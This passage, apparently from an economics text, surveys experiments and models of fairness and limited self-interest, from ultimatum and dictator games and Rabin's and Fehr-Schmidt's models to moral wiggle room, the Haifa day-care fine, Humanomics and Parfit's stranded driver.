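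Another question concerned a photocopying shop that pays its one employee $9 an hour. A factory nearby closes, and other shops can now hire reliable workers for $7. When the owner cut the employee's wage to $7, 83% of respondents called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7, 73% found it acceptable. The wage is the same in both cases, so respondents were not simply comparing what the owner and the worker received. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler proposed that people judge a firm against a reference transaction, usually the price or wage that a customer or worker is used to. In their account, people think it unfair for a firm to increase its profit by making the customer or worker worse off than under the reference transaction.

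Calling a shopkeeper unfair over the telephone costs nothing, so the same three economists ran a separate experiment in which students could give up money to act on their judgement. A student could split $12 evenly with someone who had earlier tried to keep most of the money when dividing it with another student, or split $10 evenly with someone who had divided it fairly. About three quarters chose the fair person, which cost them a dollar each. They had not been the victims of the unfair division, so they were not taking revenge.

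### Bounded self-interest

Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler brought these findings into the economic analysis of law. They described three ways in which people differ from *homo economicus*. People have bounded rationality, because their memory and ability to calculate are limited. They have bounded willpower, so a smoker may pay for a programme to help her quit. They also have bounded self-interest, because in some circumstances they care, or act as if they care, about other people, even strangers.

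Bounded self-interest differs from Becker's altruism. A parent who leaves a bequest wants his child to be well off whatever the child does. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler had in mind people who, unlike *homo economicus*, want to treat others fairly as long as the others behave fairly, and will pay to punish those who don't.

Jolls and colleagues used an example that Thaler and Robyn Dawes had taken from the countryside around Ithaca, New York. Farmers there leave vegetables on a table by the road with a cash box, and trust customers to pay. They fasten the box to the table, and its slit is too narrow for anyone to take money out. Hume would have designed the stall on the assumption that every customer was a knave who would take the vegetables and leave nothing. The farmers expect enough people to be honest about the vegetables, but not about an open box of cash. Jolls and colleagues also note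 that people do not stop at farmhouses to push money through the letter box, so the customers' honesty is not general benevolence.

Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler expected bounded self-interest to matter in law mainly when one party departs a long way from usual conduct. Suppose a court orders a factory to stop making smoke, and that clean air is worth £1,000 to the neighbour who sued, while the smoke is worth £5,000 to the factory. Under the Coase theorem, the standard prediction, the factory will pay the neighbour to let it carry on if bargaining costs nothing, so the court's decision affects who pays but not whether there is smoke. But a neighbour who thinks the factory has treated her badly may refuse to sell at any price, as a responder refuses a small offer. They also used fairness to explain why legislatures ban some sales that both parties want to make, such as the resale of tickets at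 several times their usual price. The snow-shovel survey suggests that such bans would be popular even if they made tickets or shovels harder to get.

For the same article they ran a new version of the ultimatum game, in which students each brought $5 to class and each pair divided the $10 they had contributed. The $5 was a sunk cost, so it should not have affected what anyone accepted. But the minimum that responders demanded averaged $1.94 when the experimenters supplied the $10, and between $3.21 and $3.73 across three classes when the students supplied it. In the class with the highest average, 40% of the students insisted on getting their whole $5 back.

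The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner replied in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review* that none of this was evidence against rational choice. He defined rationality as choosing suitable means to one's ends, which could include revenge or other people's welfare. He also suggested that people might have evolved to resent unfairness because our ancestors lived in small groups and dealt with the same people repeatedly. Someone who reliably got angry when cheated would be cheated less often, and that anger could persist in a laboratory where the players would never meet again.

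Posner was right that a taste for fairness is compatible with rational choice, but Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler had not denied it. They objected to adding pride or fairness to the utility function after seeing the results, because a theory that can always be revised this way predicts nothing. An evolutionary explanation has a similar weakness unless it is made more specific. It gives a reason why people might refuse small offers, but it doesn't predict whether they will refuse 10% or 40%, or explain why the minimum they accept should rise when they have paid $5 to play. To make such predictions, economists needed a formula for fairness that they could not adjust after each experiment.

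### Rabin's model of kindness

Rabin, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), began from the observation that people like to help those who help them and to hurt those who hurt them. He made utility depend on what a player thinks the other is trying to do. In a game between two people, the first player's utility is

*U*₁ = π₁ + *k*₂(1 + *k*₁)

Here π₁ is her material payoff, *k*₁ is how kind she is to the other player, and *k*₂ is how kind she believes he is being to her. If she thinks he is kind, *k*₂ is positive, and being kind in return raises her utility. If she thinks he is unkind, *k*₂ is negative, and she gains by being unkind.

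To measure kindness, Rabin compared what a player gives the other with what he could have given. A player's kindness is

(what he gives − the fair amount)/(the most he could give − the least he could give)

The fair amount is halfway between the most and the least he could give, ignoring any choice that would leave both of them worse off than some other choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate and believes the other expects the same of her. By cooperating, the other player gives her 3 when he could have given her 0. The fair amount is 1.5, so his kindness is (3 − 1.5)/3, or ½. Hers is also ½ if she cooperates, and −½ if she defects. Now suppose the stakes are small, so each point in the table adds only 0.1 to a player's utility.

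| | Utility from cooperating | Utility from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **She expects him to cooperate** | 0.3 + ½(1 + ½) = 1.05 | 0.5 + ½(1 − ½) = 0.75 |
| **She expects him to defect** | 0 − ½(1 + ½) = −0.75 | 0.1 − ½(1 − ½) = −0.15 |

The player cooperates if she expects cooperation and defects if she expects defection. This is Sen's assurance ranking, which no sympathy weight could produce. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both what Rabin called fairness equilibria, in which each player does what is best for her given her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct.

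Kindness is a ratio, so it does not grow with the stakes. If each point adds 1 to the player's utility instead of 0.1, she gets 3.75 by cooperating with a cooperator and 5.25 by defecting, so she defects. In this game she stops cooperating once a point adds more than 0.25 to her utility. This illustrates the third of three facts that Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler took from Rabin: people make sacrifices to reward kindness, they make sacrifices to punish unkindness, and they do both less when they have to give up more.

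There is good evidence that responders care about the proposer's intentions. Camerer and Thaler report that responders refuse offers only if they know that the offer is a small share of the total and that the proposer chose it rather than having it drawn at random. Van Damme and colleagues note that a responder is more likely to accept a 9-to-1 split if chance produced it or if the rules forced the proposer to be unfair. A responder who cared only about money, or only about the gap between the two payoffs, would treat random and deliberate offers alike.

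But Rabin's model is hard to use. A modeller has to know what each player believes about the other's beliefs, and people with different beliefs may behave differently in the same game. It also covers only two players and ignores the order in which they move, so it cannot represent a market or a responder who sees an offer before deciding.

### Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out so that they could apply one simple model to markets and groups as well as pairs. They assumed that some people dislike unequal payoffs and will give up money to reduce the inequality between themselves and others. If player *i* receives *x*ᵢ and player *j* receives *x*ⱼ, player *i*'s utility is

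*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

Only one of the last two terms can apply at a time. If *i* has less than *j*, her utility falls by α times the difference, and if she has more, it falls by β times the difference. With several other players, she compares herself with each of them and averages the results, but does not care about inequality among the others.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0 and no greater than α, so that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They knew that some people enjoy being ahead, but argued that such people would hardly affect the results of the games they studied. They also required β to be less than 1, since a person with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 who is behind will give up a dollar to reduce the other player's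 payoff by $1.25.

When she is ahead, her utility is (1 − β)*x*ᵢ + β*x*ⱼ, so she makes the same choices as someone with a sympathy weight λ of β/(1 − β). When she is behind, her sympathy weight is in effect −α/(1 + α). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, she values a pound for the other person like a gain of about 33p for herself when she is ahead, and like a loss of 50p when she is behind.

Suppose a responder is offered a share *s* of £1, and *s* is less than half. If she accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility from accepting is

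*s* − α(1 − 2*s*)

Her utility from refusing is 0, because both players then get nothing. She accepts if *s*(1 + 2α) is at least α, which means that she refuses any share below

α/(1 + 2α)

With an α of 0.5 she refuses anything below a quarter, and with an α of 1 anything below a third. This minimum stays below half however large α is, so she always accepts an even split.

A dictator who gives away a share *s*, up to half, is ahead by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is

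1 − *s* − β(1 − 2*s*) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)*s*

If β is above one half, each extra penny the dictator gives raises her utility until the split is equal, so she gives exactly half. If β is below one half, each penny she gives lowers her utility, so she gives nothing. If β is exactly one half, she is indifferent between the two.

This is wrong about the 60% of Forsythe's dictators who gave something but less than half, as Fehr and Schmidt admitted. They suggested that the discomfort of being ahead may grow faster than the gap. For example, if a dictator subtracts half the square of the gap from her payoff instead of a fixed multiple of the gap, she does best by giving a quarter. This change fits the evidence, but it also leaves the modeller free to choose how the discomfort grows with the gap.

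### One set of numbers for several games

Fehr and Schmidt wanted to show that a single mixture of people could explain behaviour in different games. They based the mixture on ultimatum results. They assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. A proposer who knows these proportions but not whom she is facing has the following choices when dividing £100:

| Offer | Chance that the responder accepts | Average payoff to the proposer |
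|---|---|---|
| A penny | 30% | £30 |
| £25 | 60% | £45 |
| £33.33 | 90% | £60 |
| £44.44 | 100% | £55.56 |

A selfish proposer therefore offers a third. By the same calculation, a proposer with a β between about 0.235 and 0.5 offers £44.44, and one with a β above 0.5 offers £50. In experiments, roughly 30% of proposers offered less than 40% of the money, 30% offered between 40% and just under half, and 40% offered half. Fehr and Schmidt gave these three groups βs of 0, 0.25 and 0.6 respectively.

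They then applied the numbers to markets. In an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers competed to make the best offer to a single responder. Within about six rounds the responder was getting practically everything. The model predicts this for any values of the players' α and β, because here too no single trader can make the outcome fairer.

Another experiment had one proposer and several competing responders. If even one of five responders has an α of 0, that person will accept an offer of zero, so the others cannot enforce a fair split by refusing. With 30% of people having an α of 0, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. By the fifth round, 71% of responders were willing to accept zero. Proposers were still offering 15% on average, although their offers had fallen in every round.

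The hardest test was a public goods game, in which four players each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common fund. In a typical version, each pound contributed pays each of the four players 40p, so the group gains 60p but the contributor loses 60p. By the last round, 73% of players contribute nothing. If players can pay to reduce each other's payoffs, about 80% contribute everything. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that about 61% of random groups would contain enough people who were both willing to contribute and angry enough to punish those who didn't. Their figure is below 80%, but the self-interest assumption predicts no contributions with or without punishment, since a selfish player would not pay to punish anyone in the last round.

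The model does less well with the snow shovels and with the class in which students brought their own $5. Raising a price or losing $5 changes the reference point people use to judge fairness, whereas Fehr and Schmidt took an equal split as the reference point in the laboratory. If both players lose $5 whatever happens, the gap between them stays the same, so the responder's minimum should not change. The average minimum of $1.94 implies an α of about 0.3, and a minimum of $3.73 implies an α of about 1.5. The utility function can represent a responder with either α, but it cannot explain why bringing $5 to class should change α from one value to the other.

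### Did Fehr and Schmidt choose the numbers to fit?

Avner Shaked attacked Fehr and Schmidt's model in a 2005 pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the model as a case study of what they saw as wrong with their field. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of choosing the parameters to fit the data and of claiming more for inequity aversion than the data could support.

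This charge is serious because the model's prediction of cooperation depends on setting β at 0.6. The ultimatum offers show only that 40% of proposers have a β above 0.5. In the public goods game, a player who withholds a pound while the others contribute gains 60p but moves a pound ahead of everyone else, which lowers her utility by β. She is therefore willing to contribute only if β is at least 0.6. If Fehr and Schmidt had chosen 0.55, the model would have fitted the ultimatum game equally well, but it would have predicted that nobody would contribute in the public goods game.

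The 61% also depends on the 40% with a high β being the same people as the 40% with an α of at least 1. If the two traits were unrelated, only about 24% of groups would meet the conditions. The evidence from ultimatum games does not settle whether they are the same people, because each person usually plays only one role.

Fehr and Schmidt replied that Binmore and Shaked were attacking a straw man, and explained in what sense they had "calibrated" the model. Their reply has some support in their original article, where they called the comparison across games "rather crude" and only a first test of whether the theory might fit the quantities. Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended inequality aversion by citing many other experiments. In a rejoinder also titled *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked observed that neither Fehr and Schmidt nor Eckel and Gintis had disputed any of their statements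 of fact.

The evidence that Eckel and Gintis cite strongly supports the claim that people are often not selfish. It gives much weaker support for describing them with α and β, let alone for the claim that 40% of people have a β of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt had themselves proposed a better test in 1999, which was to have the same people play several games and see whether the parameters estimated from one game predicted what each person did in the others. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann published such a test in 2011 and found that the model predicted the behaviour of the whole group fairly well but did much worse at predicting individuals. This suggests that a person's α and β are not stable across games, even if the right mixture of values can reproduce the averages.

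### How many people are selfish?

Later researchers have estimated the types from people's choices instead of assuming them. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk had 174 students in Zurich each make more than a hundred choices between two ways of dividing money, and repeated the exercise a few months later. Some choices followed a kind or unkind act by the other person and some did not, so the researchers could estimate concern about payoffs separately from the desire to repay kindness or unkindness.

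The students fell into three types. Roughly 40% were strongly altruistic, about half were moderately altruistic, and the remaining tenth or so were selfish, except that they were willing to pay to reduce the other person's payoff when they were behind. No type was purely selfish. Most students were the same type in both sessions, which were months apart, and the types helped predict what they did in other games.

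These results conflict with part of Fehr and Schmidt's earlier model. As the model predicts, all three types cared more about the other person when they were ahead than when they were behind. But the two altruistic types, about nine tenths of the sample, put a positive weight on the other person's payoff even when they were behind, which would require a negative α. If most people do not mind being behind for its own sake, many refusals in ultimatum games are probably punishments for unkindness, as in Rabin's model, rather than attempts to reduce inequality.

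This does not show that nobody is selfish. A moderate altruist will give up a little to help someone a lot, but she may keep everything in a dictator game, where each pound she gives away gains the other person only a pound. She would then be among the 36% in Engel's meta-analysis who gave nothing. Students in Zurich are also an unusual group. In *Social Preferences* (2025), Fehr and Gary Charness surveyed evidence from broader populations and concluded that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind and a minority are purely self-interested.

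The proportions depend on which motives the researchers include in the model. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's model allows for people who care about others' payoffs or want to repay kindness, but not for someone with a Kantian motive, who shares because she would want everyone in her position to share. If she took part in their experiment, they would probably classify her as an altruist.

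## How moral motives change with the setting

The models of Edgeworth, Becker, and Fehr and Schmidt give each person fixed weights on what others receive. But experiments since 2000 have found that many people stop sharing after changes that would not matter to anyone with fixed weights. Some of these changes affect what people know or what they are allowed to do. Others are fines and minimum requirements, which can weaken the reasons people already had for behaving well.

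### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether dictators share because they care about the result or because they dislike looking unfair. Dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6 and the recipient $1, and option B, which paid each $5 (design described in Spiekermann 2013, *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*). When they could see all the payoffs, 74% chose B.

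Other dictators also got $6 from A and $5 from B, but they did not know what the recipient would get. There was an even chance that the recipient would get $1 from A and $5 from B, as before, or $5 from A and $1 from B. Dictators could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. 44% did not click, and 86% of those dictators chose A. Among those who clicked and learned that A would leave the recipient with $1, only 25% chose A.

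A fixed sympathy weight λ cannot explain this. Suppose a dictator maximises her own money plus λ times the recipient's. When she can see the payoffs, A is worth 6 + λ to her and B is worth 5 + 5λ, so she chooses B if λ is above 1/4. When the payoffs are hidden and she doesn't click, she should take A, which is worth 6 + 3λ on average. If she clicks, she can choose B when A would hurt the recipient and A otherwise, which is worth 5.5 + 5λ on average. Clicking is therefore better if λ is above 1/4. So everyone who would choose B with the payoffs in view should click, and only the 26% who chose A have no reason to. The same holds in the Fehr–Schmidt model for anyone whose β is above 1/5.

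Only 32 dictators played with hidden payoffs, but later experiments support the result. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original paper, confirmed it with a double-blind design. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. The chance to stay ignorant lowered altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. That is a large effect, but many participants still chose altruistically when they could have used ignorance as an excuse.

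Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to others or themselves. Spiekermann suggests that some dictators may sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they don't know what their choice will do. But he also argues that people should find out what their choice will do if that is easy and would help them act well, which would make these dictators wrong about what fairness requires. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, object that the original explanation fails to separate several mechanisms. A dictator may expect others to think less badly of her, believe that the usual norm no longer applies, or expect to feel less guilty. Larson and Capra's result suggests that fear of the experimenter's opinion is not the only motive.

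People can also adjust their idea of what is fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which two people each prepared ten letters for posting. The experimenter credited them at different rates per letter and told them that the rates were arbitrary. One of the two, the dictator, always had the higher rate and then divided the total. Dictators kept 59% on average. They next divided money between two strangers who had done the same work at the same unequal rates. They had nothing to gain this time, but 39% of those whose choices fitted Konow's theory still favoured the stranger with the higher rate. People who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally.

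Spiekermann notes that the dictators may simply have identified with the stranger who was in their earlier position. If they had instead persuaded themselves to accept a convenient rule, that would be a problem for Adam Smith's impartial spectator. A person who imagines the spectator also decides what the spectator knows and which rules the spectator applies, and may be as biased in those decisions as in decisions about the money.

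### Giving when taking is possible

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) varied what dictators could do. List gave two students $5 each and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 that she could share. In a second version she could also take $1 from the recipient, and in a third she could take all $5. In a fourth she could again take $5, but both students had first earned their money by handling mail for a charity.

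| What the dictator could do | Share who gave anything | Average transfer | Median transfer | λ implied by the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 | 0.67 |
| Give, or take up to $1 | 35% | $0.33 | $0 | 0.50 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 | 0.03 |
| The same, with earned money | 6% | −$1.00 | $0 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes logarithmic utility, as in the earlier example of dividing £100. A dictator who gives $1 ends with $9 and leaves the recipient with $6, so her λ is 6/9, or about 0.67. One who takes $4.50 ends with $14.50 and leaves the recipient with 50 cents, which implies a λ of about 0.03. These dictators were students at the same university, and it's hard to believe that those in one room cared twenty times as much about strangers as those in another.

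A dictator who gives $1 when she could give nothing prefers giving $1. The chance to take $1 gives her no reason to switch to giving nothing, though a dictator who would have given nothing might now take the dollar. If the weights were fixed, the share of givers should therefore have stayed at about 71%, but it fell by half. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar result in an experiment he ran before List's but did not publish until 2008. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and the option to take made them less willing to give.

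List suggests that people infer what the experimenter expects from the options they are given. If you are handed $5 and can only share it or keep it, keeping everything is the most selfish choice, but it looks restrained if you could also take the other person's money. Still, the dictators were not completely selfish. At least half of those who could take $5 left the recipient something. When both people had earned their money, two thirds of the 47 dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 took anything. The majority's choice probably matches what Smith's runner would do, since he owes his rivals no help but may not trip them.

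### From the laboratory to the market

Steven Levitt and List argued in 2007 that laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much people care about others in ordinary markets. They wrote a person's utility as

*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

Here *a* is the agent's action, *v* the stakes, *n* the social norms that apply and *s* how closely others are watching. *W* is what she gets from the money, and *M* is the moral cost or benefit of the action. In a laboratory, people who volunteered for a study make an unfamiliar choice over small sums while a researcher watches. All of this may raise the moral cost of selfishness. A trader in a market makes familiar choices, often for more money and without a researcher watching, and may have picked the job because hard bargaining doesn't bother him.

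List found some evidence among sports-card dealers that moral motives change with the setting. In a laboratory-style game, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more. On the floor of a trade show, out-of-town dealers, who had little reputation to protect there, hardly did so when the same kind of buyer approached them.

Colin Camerer replied that the card data were weaker than they looked, because behaviour did not differ reliably between the laboratory and market conditions that matched most closely. He also reviewed other studies comparing the two settings and found no replicated case in which laboratory results failed to carry over when experimenters had deliberately matched the setting to the field. But this defends only experiments that resemble the situation of interest, and the dictator game resembles very few real situations. In 2019 Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez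 compared people's choices in several such games with the same people's behaviour outside them, such as giving to charity, and found that the choices explained the behaviour poorly.

Camerer is probably right that laboratories do not produce a special kind of false behaviour. List's own experiment shows that behaviour can differ greatly between two rooms of the same laboratory. Either way, a researcher studying how nurses treat patients should not use a sympathy weight estimated from students dividing $10.

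### A fine in Haifa and a minimum in Zurich

Governments and employers often change the setting on purpose by attaching money to good or bad conduct. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children whose parents arrived late. After four weeks of counting late parents, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for anyone more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

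The number of late parents about doubled within a few weeks in the centres with the fine. When the centres dropped the fine three months later, parents kept arriving late at the higher rate. There was no such change in the other four centres.

The title of Gneezy and Rustichini's paper, "A Fine Is a Price", suggests one explanation, that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher and now felt they were buying her time. The paper also offers an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents may have worried that the centre would do something drastic about persistent lateness, such as expelling the child, and concluded from the small fine that it would not. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. It also doesn't show that fines in general fail, since few parents would have been late if the fine were 500 shekels.

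Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld ran a laboratory experiment in Zurich that separated the effects of control from those of payment. An agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal first decided whether to require a minimum gift, which was set at a different level for each of three groups. A purely self-interested agent would give nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum when one was required, so a principal facing such agents should always require it.

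| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift if the principal left the agent free | Average gift if the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The two lower minimums cost principals money. Most principals left the agents free, so they seem to have expected this. Agents gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when the principal did. The principal's distrust evidently bothered them, which fits Rabin's view that people respond to intentions. The highest minimum made up for its losses by forcing agents who would have given less to give 20 points.

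The size of the effect is uncertain. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment several times and reported in 2012 that control discouraged some agents, but usually not enough to leave the principal worse off.

### Bowles on rules for knaves

The economist Samuel Bowles used such findings to argue against designing rules as though everyone were selfish. In *The Moral Economy* (2016) he criticised the assumption that incentives and morals are separable, so that a fine, for example, adds a selfish reason to behave well without changing people's moral reasons. John Stuart Mill made a similar assumption when he compared human motives to the forces on a planet. If the assumption is false, rules designed for selfish people may make more people selfish.

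Bowles opened the book with the example of the Boston fire department. In 2001 the commissioner suspected that firefighters were abusing their unlimited sick leave, so he limited it to 15 days a year and docked the pay of anyone who took more. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before. Many were presumably retaliating in a labour dispute and had not necessarily become more selfish, but the commissioner's incentives still backfired.

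In a 2012 survey of about fifty experiments, Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes distinguished several ways this can happen. An incentive can be bad news about the person who imposes it, as when a principal sets a minimum and the agent infers that he doesn't trust her. It can make a decision seem like a business matter, where people think it's acceptable to look after themselves. It can also make people feel controlled, so they resist to show that the choice is theirs. In these three cases, people may keep the same underlying values and may behave well again once the incentive is removed. Finally, people who live under an incentive for a long time may acquire different values, which would be much harder to reverse.

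Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a likely example of framing in Switzerland in 1993. They asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community, and 51% said yes. When they asked again and added that the government would compensate residents every year, only 25% said yes. The payment may have made residents see accepting the store as a sale rather than a civic duty. But residents may also have taken it as a sign that the store was dangerous, which would be a selfish reason to refuse.

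Boitani (2026), in *Homo Economicus, Selfishness, Ethics and Economics*, thinks economists may have made people more selfish by persuading them that acting like *homo economicus* is rational and morally acceptable. He calls this a "nocebo effect", after the harm a patient can suffer from expecting a treatment to hurt. His claim is about lasting values, and neither the day-care study nor a one-hour experiment is good evidence for it. The Haifa parents who kept arriving late after the fine ended may have acquired new values, or they may just have learned that nothing terrible happened to late parents.

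Incentives can also support morals. In 2002 Ireland introduced a 15-cent tax on plastic shopping bags, and within weeks people were using over 90% fewer. The tax was small, like the Haifa fine, but it followed a publicity campaign about litter. Bowles thought the campaign had let shoppers see the tax as a reminder of a public duty rather than the price of ignoring it. The punishments that sustain contributions in public goods games may work partly for a similar reason, since a player who pays to punish someone clearly isn't trying to profit.

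Incentives can also help by reassuring people that others will do their part. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the player who subtracts 3 from her utility when she defects against a cooperator prefers to cooperate if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to do so. Suppose that 40% of the population are like her and 60% are selfish. Nobody cooperates, because even if everyone like her did, she would meet a cooperator only 40% of the time. Now suppose that the threat of a fine frightens half of the selfish players, or 30% of the population, into cooperating. People like her can then expect up to 70% to cooperate, so it makes sense for them to join in. The fine directly changes the behaviour of 30% of the population and makes it possible for another 40%, who were already willing to cooperate if enough others did, to do so.

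### What survives of Hume's maxim

Bowles's objection to Hume's maxim is that supposing every man a knave can have a cost, and the Falk and Kosfeld experiment suggests how to compare that cost with the benefit. Suppose a fraction *k* of agents are knaves who give nothing unless they have to, and a minimum of *m* makes them give *m*. Suppose the others still give more than the minimum, but *d* less than they would have given freely. The minimum then raises the average gift only if

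*km* > (1 − *k*)*d*

If a third of agents are knaves and the others give 35 points when free and 25 when controlled, a minimum of 10 lowers the average from 23.3 to 20. The minimum has to be above 20 to raise the average, or above 10 if half the agents are knaves.

Hume was writing about parliaments, where *m* is large. A minister who steals the treasury or refuses to leave office does far more harm than a resentful official who stops working late, so a constitution should probably still assume the worst about people with that much power. The maxim is least useful where a rule can enforce only a small part of what matters. A hospital can require a nurse to arrive on time but cannot list everything she should notice about a patient. If strict timekeeping makes her care less about patients, *m* is small and *d* may be large.

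The experiments on wilful ignorance give Hume some unexpected support. *Refounding Law and Economics* (Zamir 2019) argues that mostly unconscious processes lead well-meaning people to make self-serving decisions, so standard economics often predicts behaviour correctly even though its account of motives is too simple. If so, a legislature should guard against conflicts of interest even among honest officials. But a threat of punishment may do little to deter an official who doesn't realise that he is favouring himself. It may work better to show him the awkward facts or to let someone else decide. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, about three quarters of dictators chose fairly without any threat of punishment when they could not avoid seeing the payoffs.

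Precautions also need not insult people. Customers at the vegetable stalls near Ithaca have little reason to take offence at a cash box fastened to the table.

### Propriety instead of preferences

Economists can respond to this by adding terms to the utility function, as Levitt and List did with norms and scrutiny. Vernon Smith, whose market experiments had seemed to confirm the selfish model, came to think this approach was wrong. In *Humanomics* (2019), he and Bart Wilson went back to *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* and explained conduct by rules about what is proper in a given situation. They accepted that people prefer more money to less, and argued that people need to know this about each other, since I can recognise your gift as a kindness only if I know you would have liked to keep the money.

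Smith and Wilson drew on Adam Smith's principle that we feel grateful for a benefit, and want to reward it, only if the giver meant to do us good. In a trust game, the second player should therefore be more generous to a first player who chose to trust her than to one who had no choice. Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith ran such a test in 2003. The first player could end the game with 20 for each player or pass the decision to the second player, who could choose 25 each or take 30 and leave the first player 15. In another version, the first player had no choice and the second player always decided.

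About 65% of second players chose 25 each when the first player had chosen to pass, compared with about 33% when the rules had forced the move. The second player's options were identical in both versions. If only payoffs mattered, she should choose 25 each in either version if her sympathy weight is above 1/2, or if her β is above 1/3. The difference is therefore good evidence that payoffs alone don't explain her choice.

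The experiment is weaker evidence for Humanomics. It came sixteen years before the book, so Smith and Wilson were explaining a result they already knew. Rabin's model, which uses a utility function, also predicts that people will reward deliberate kindness but not forced moves. To decide between the two approaches, an experimenter would need a case in which propriety requires something that a taste for returning kindness would not lead people to do.

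Rules of propriety can be measured beforehand, which matters because they are easy to invent after the fact. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked people to rate how socially appropriate each choice in a dictator game was, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. In one version the dictator started with all $10. In another each player started with $5 and the dictator could give or take, so the possible final divisions were the same. People rated leaving the recipient with nothing as less appropriate if the dictator had to take money to do it, and other people who played the game were more generous in that version, as expected from the ratings. Krupka and Weber then put the ratings into a utility function. Smith and Wilson are right that conduct depends on what is proper in the situation, but an economist can accept this and still model people as maximising utility, provided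 that she measures the norm in each situation and doesn't assume that the weight people put on others' payoffs is the same in all of them.

In 2026 the journal Cosmos + Taxis published a symposium on whether Humanomics should replace conventional economics or add to it. In his introduction, Michael Thomas contrasted Humanomics with behavioural economics, which he said treats departures from the selfish prediction as irrational. That is a fair complaint about some work on errors of judgement, but it doesn't apply to the models of Fehr and Schmidt or of Rabin, in which fair-minded players are perfectly rational.

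Adam Martin uses Wicksteed's idea of non-tuism to separate making rules from acting under them. In his view, people think about one another when they form rules such as those of property. Once they have the rules, each can deal with strangers while thinking mainly of her own purposes, which saves a great deal of mental effort. Jordan Lofthouse warns that moral sentiments can make voters' judgement worse. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by holding a mistaken belief that makes her feel virtuous, and her friends may reward her for it.

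Daniel D'Amico's article is titled "Self-interest is more important than sympathy, a friendly reminder". According to Thomas, it argues for a balance between the two, which is milder than the title. D'Amico points out that almost everyone in the eighteenth century already took moral sentiments seriously, while the defence of self-interest by Mandeville and later Adam Smith was new and threatening. He also thinks the self-interested model's success in describing behaviour is a useful check on economists who call people irrational and then propose to manage them.

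The history is a good reason not to read Adam Smith as a critic of self-interest, but it cannot show which motive matters more. Self-interest matters more for predicting next month's wheat price. In McCabe, Rigdon and Smith's experiment, the second player in each pair could gain 5 by taking 30 instead of 25, and how many did so depended on whether the first player had chosen to trust them.

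## Why limited self-interest can pay and persist

Second players who repay trust, dictators who share and responders who refuse low offers all leave with less money than a selfish person would in their place. If unselfish people always did worse, we would expect selfishness to spread as people copied whoever did well. Since the 1980s, philosophers and economists have found several reasons why this need not happen. Most of these reasons depend on whether other people can tell what sort of person they are dealing with.

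### Parfit's stranded driver

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that a man may make his own life go worse by being purely self-interested, that is, by never doing anything he believes will be worse for him. Suppose such a man's car breaks down at night in a desert. The only other driver nearby stops, and he promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He knows he won't pay, because once he is home, paying would only make him worse off. He is a hopeless liar, so she can tell, and she drives off without him. If he were someone who kept his promises even when this made him worse off, she would have believed him and taken him home.

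Pure self-interest can also make a person worse off when nobody else is watching. Parfit imagined a writer, Kate, who cares so much about the quality of her books that she works until she is exhausted and depressed. If she cared less about them, she would work less hard, but she would find the work boring and her life would be worse overall.

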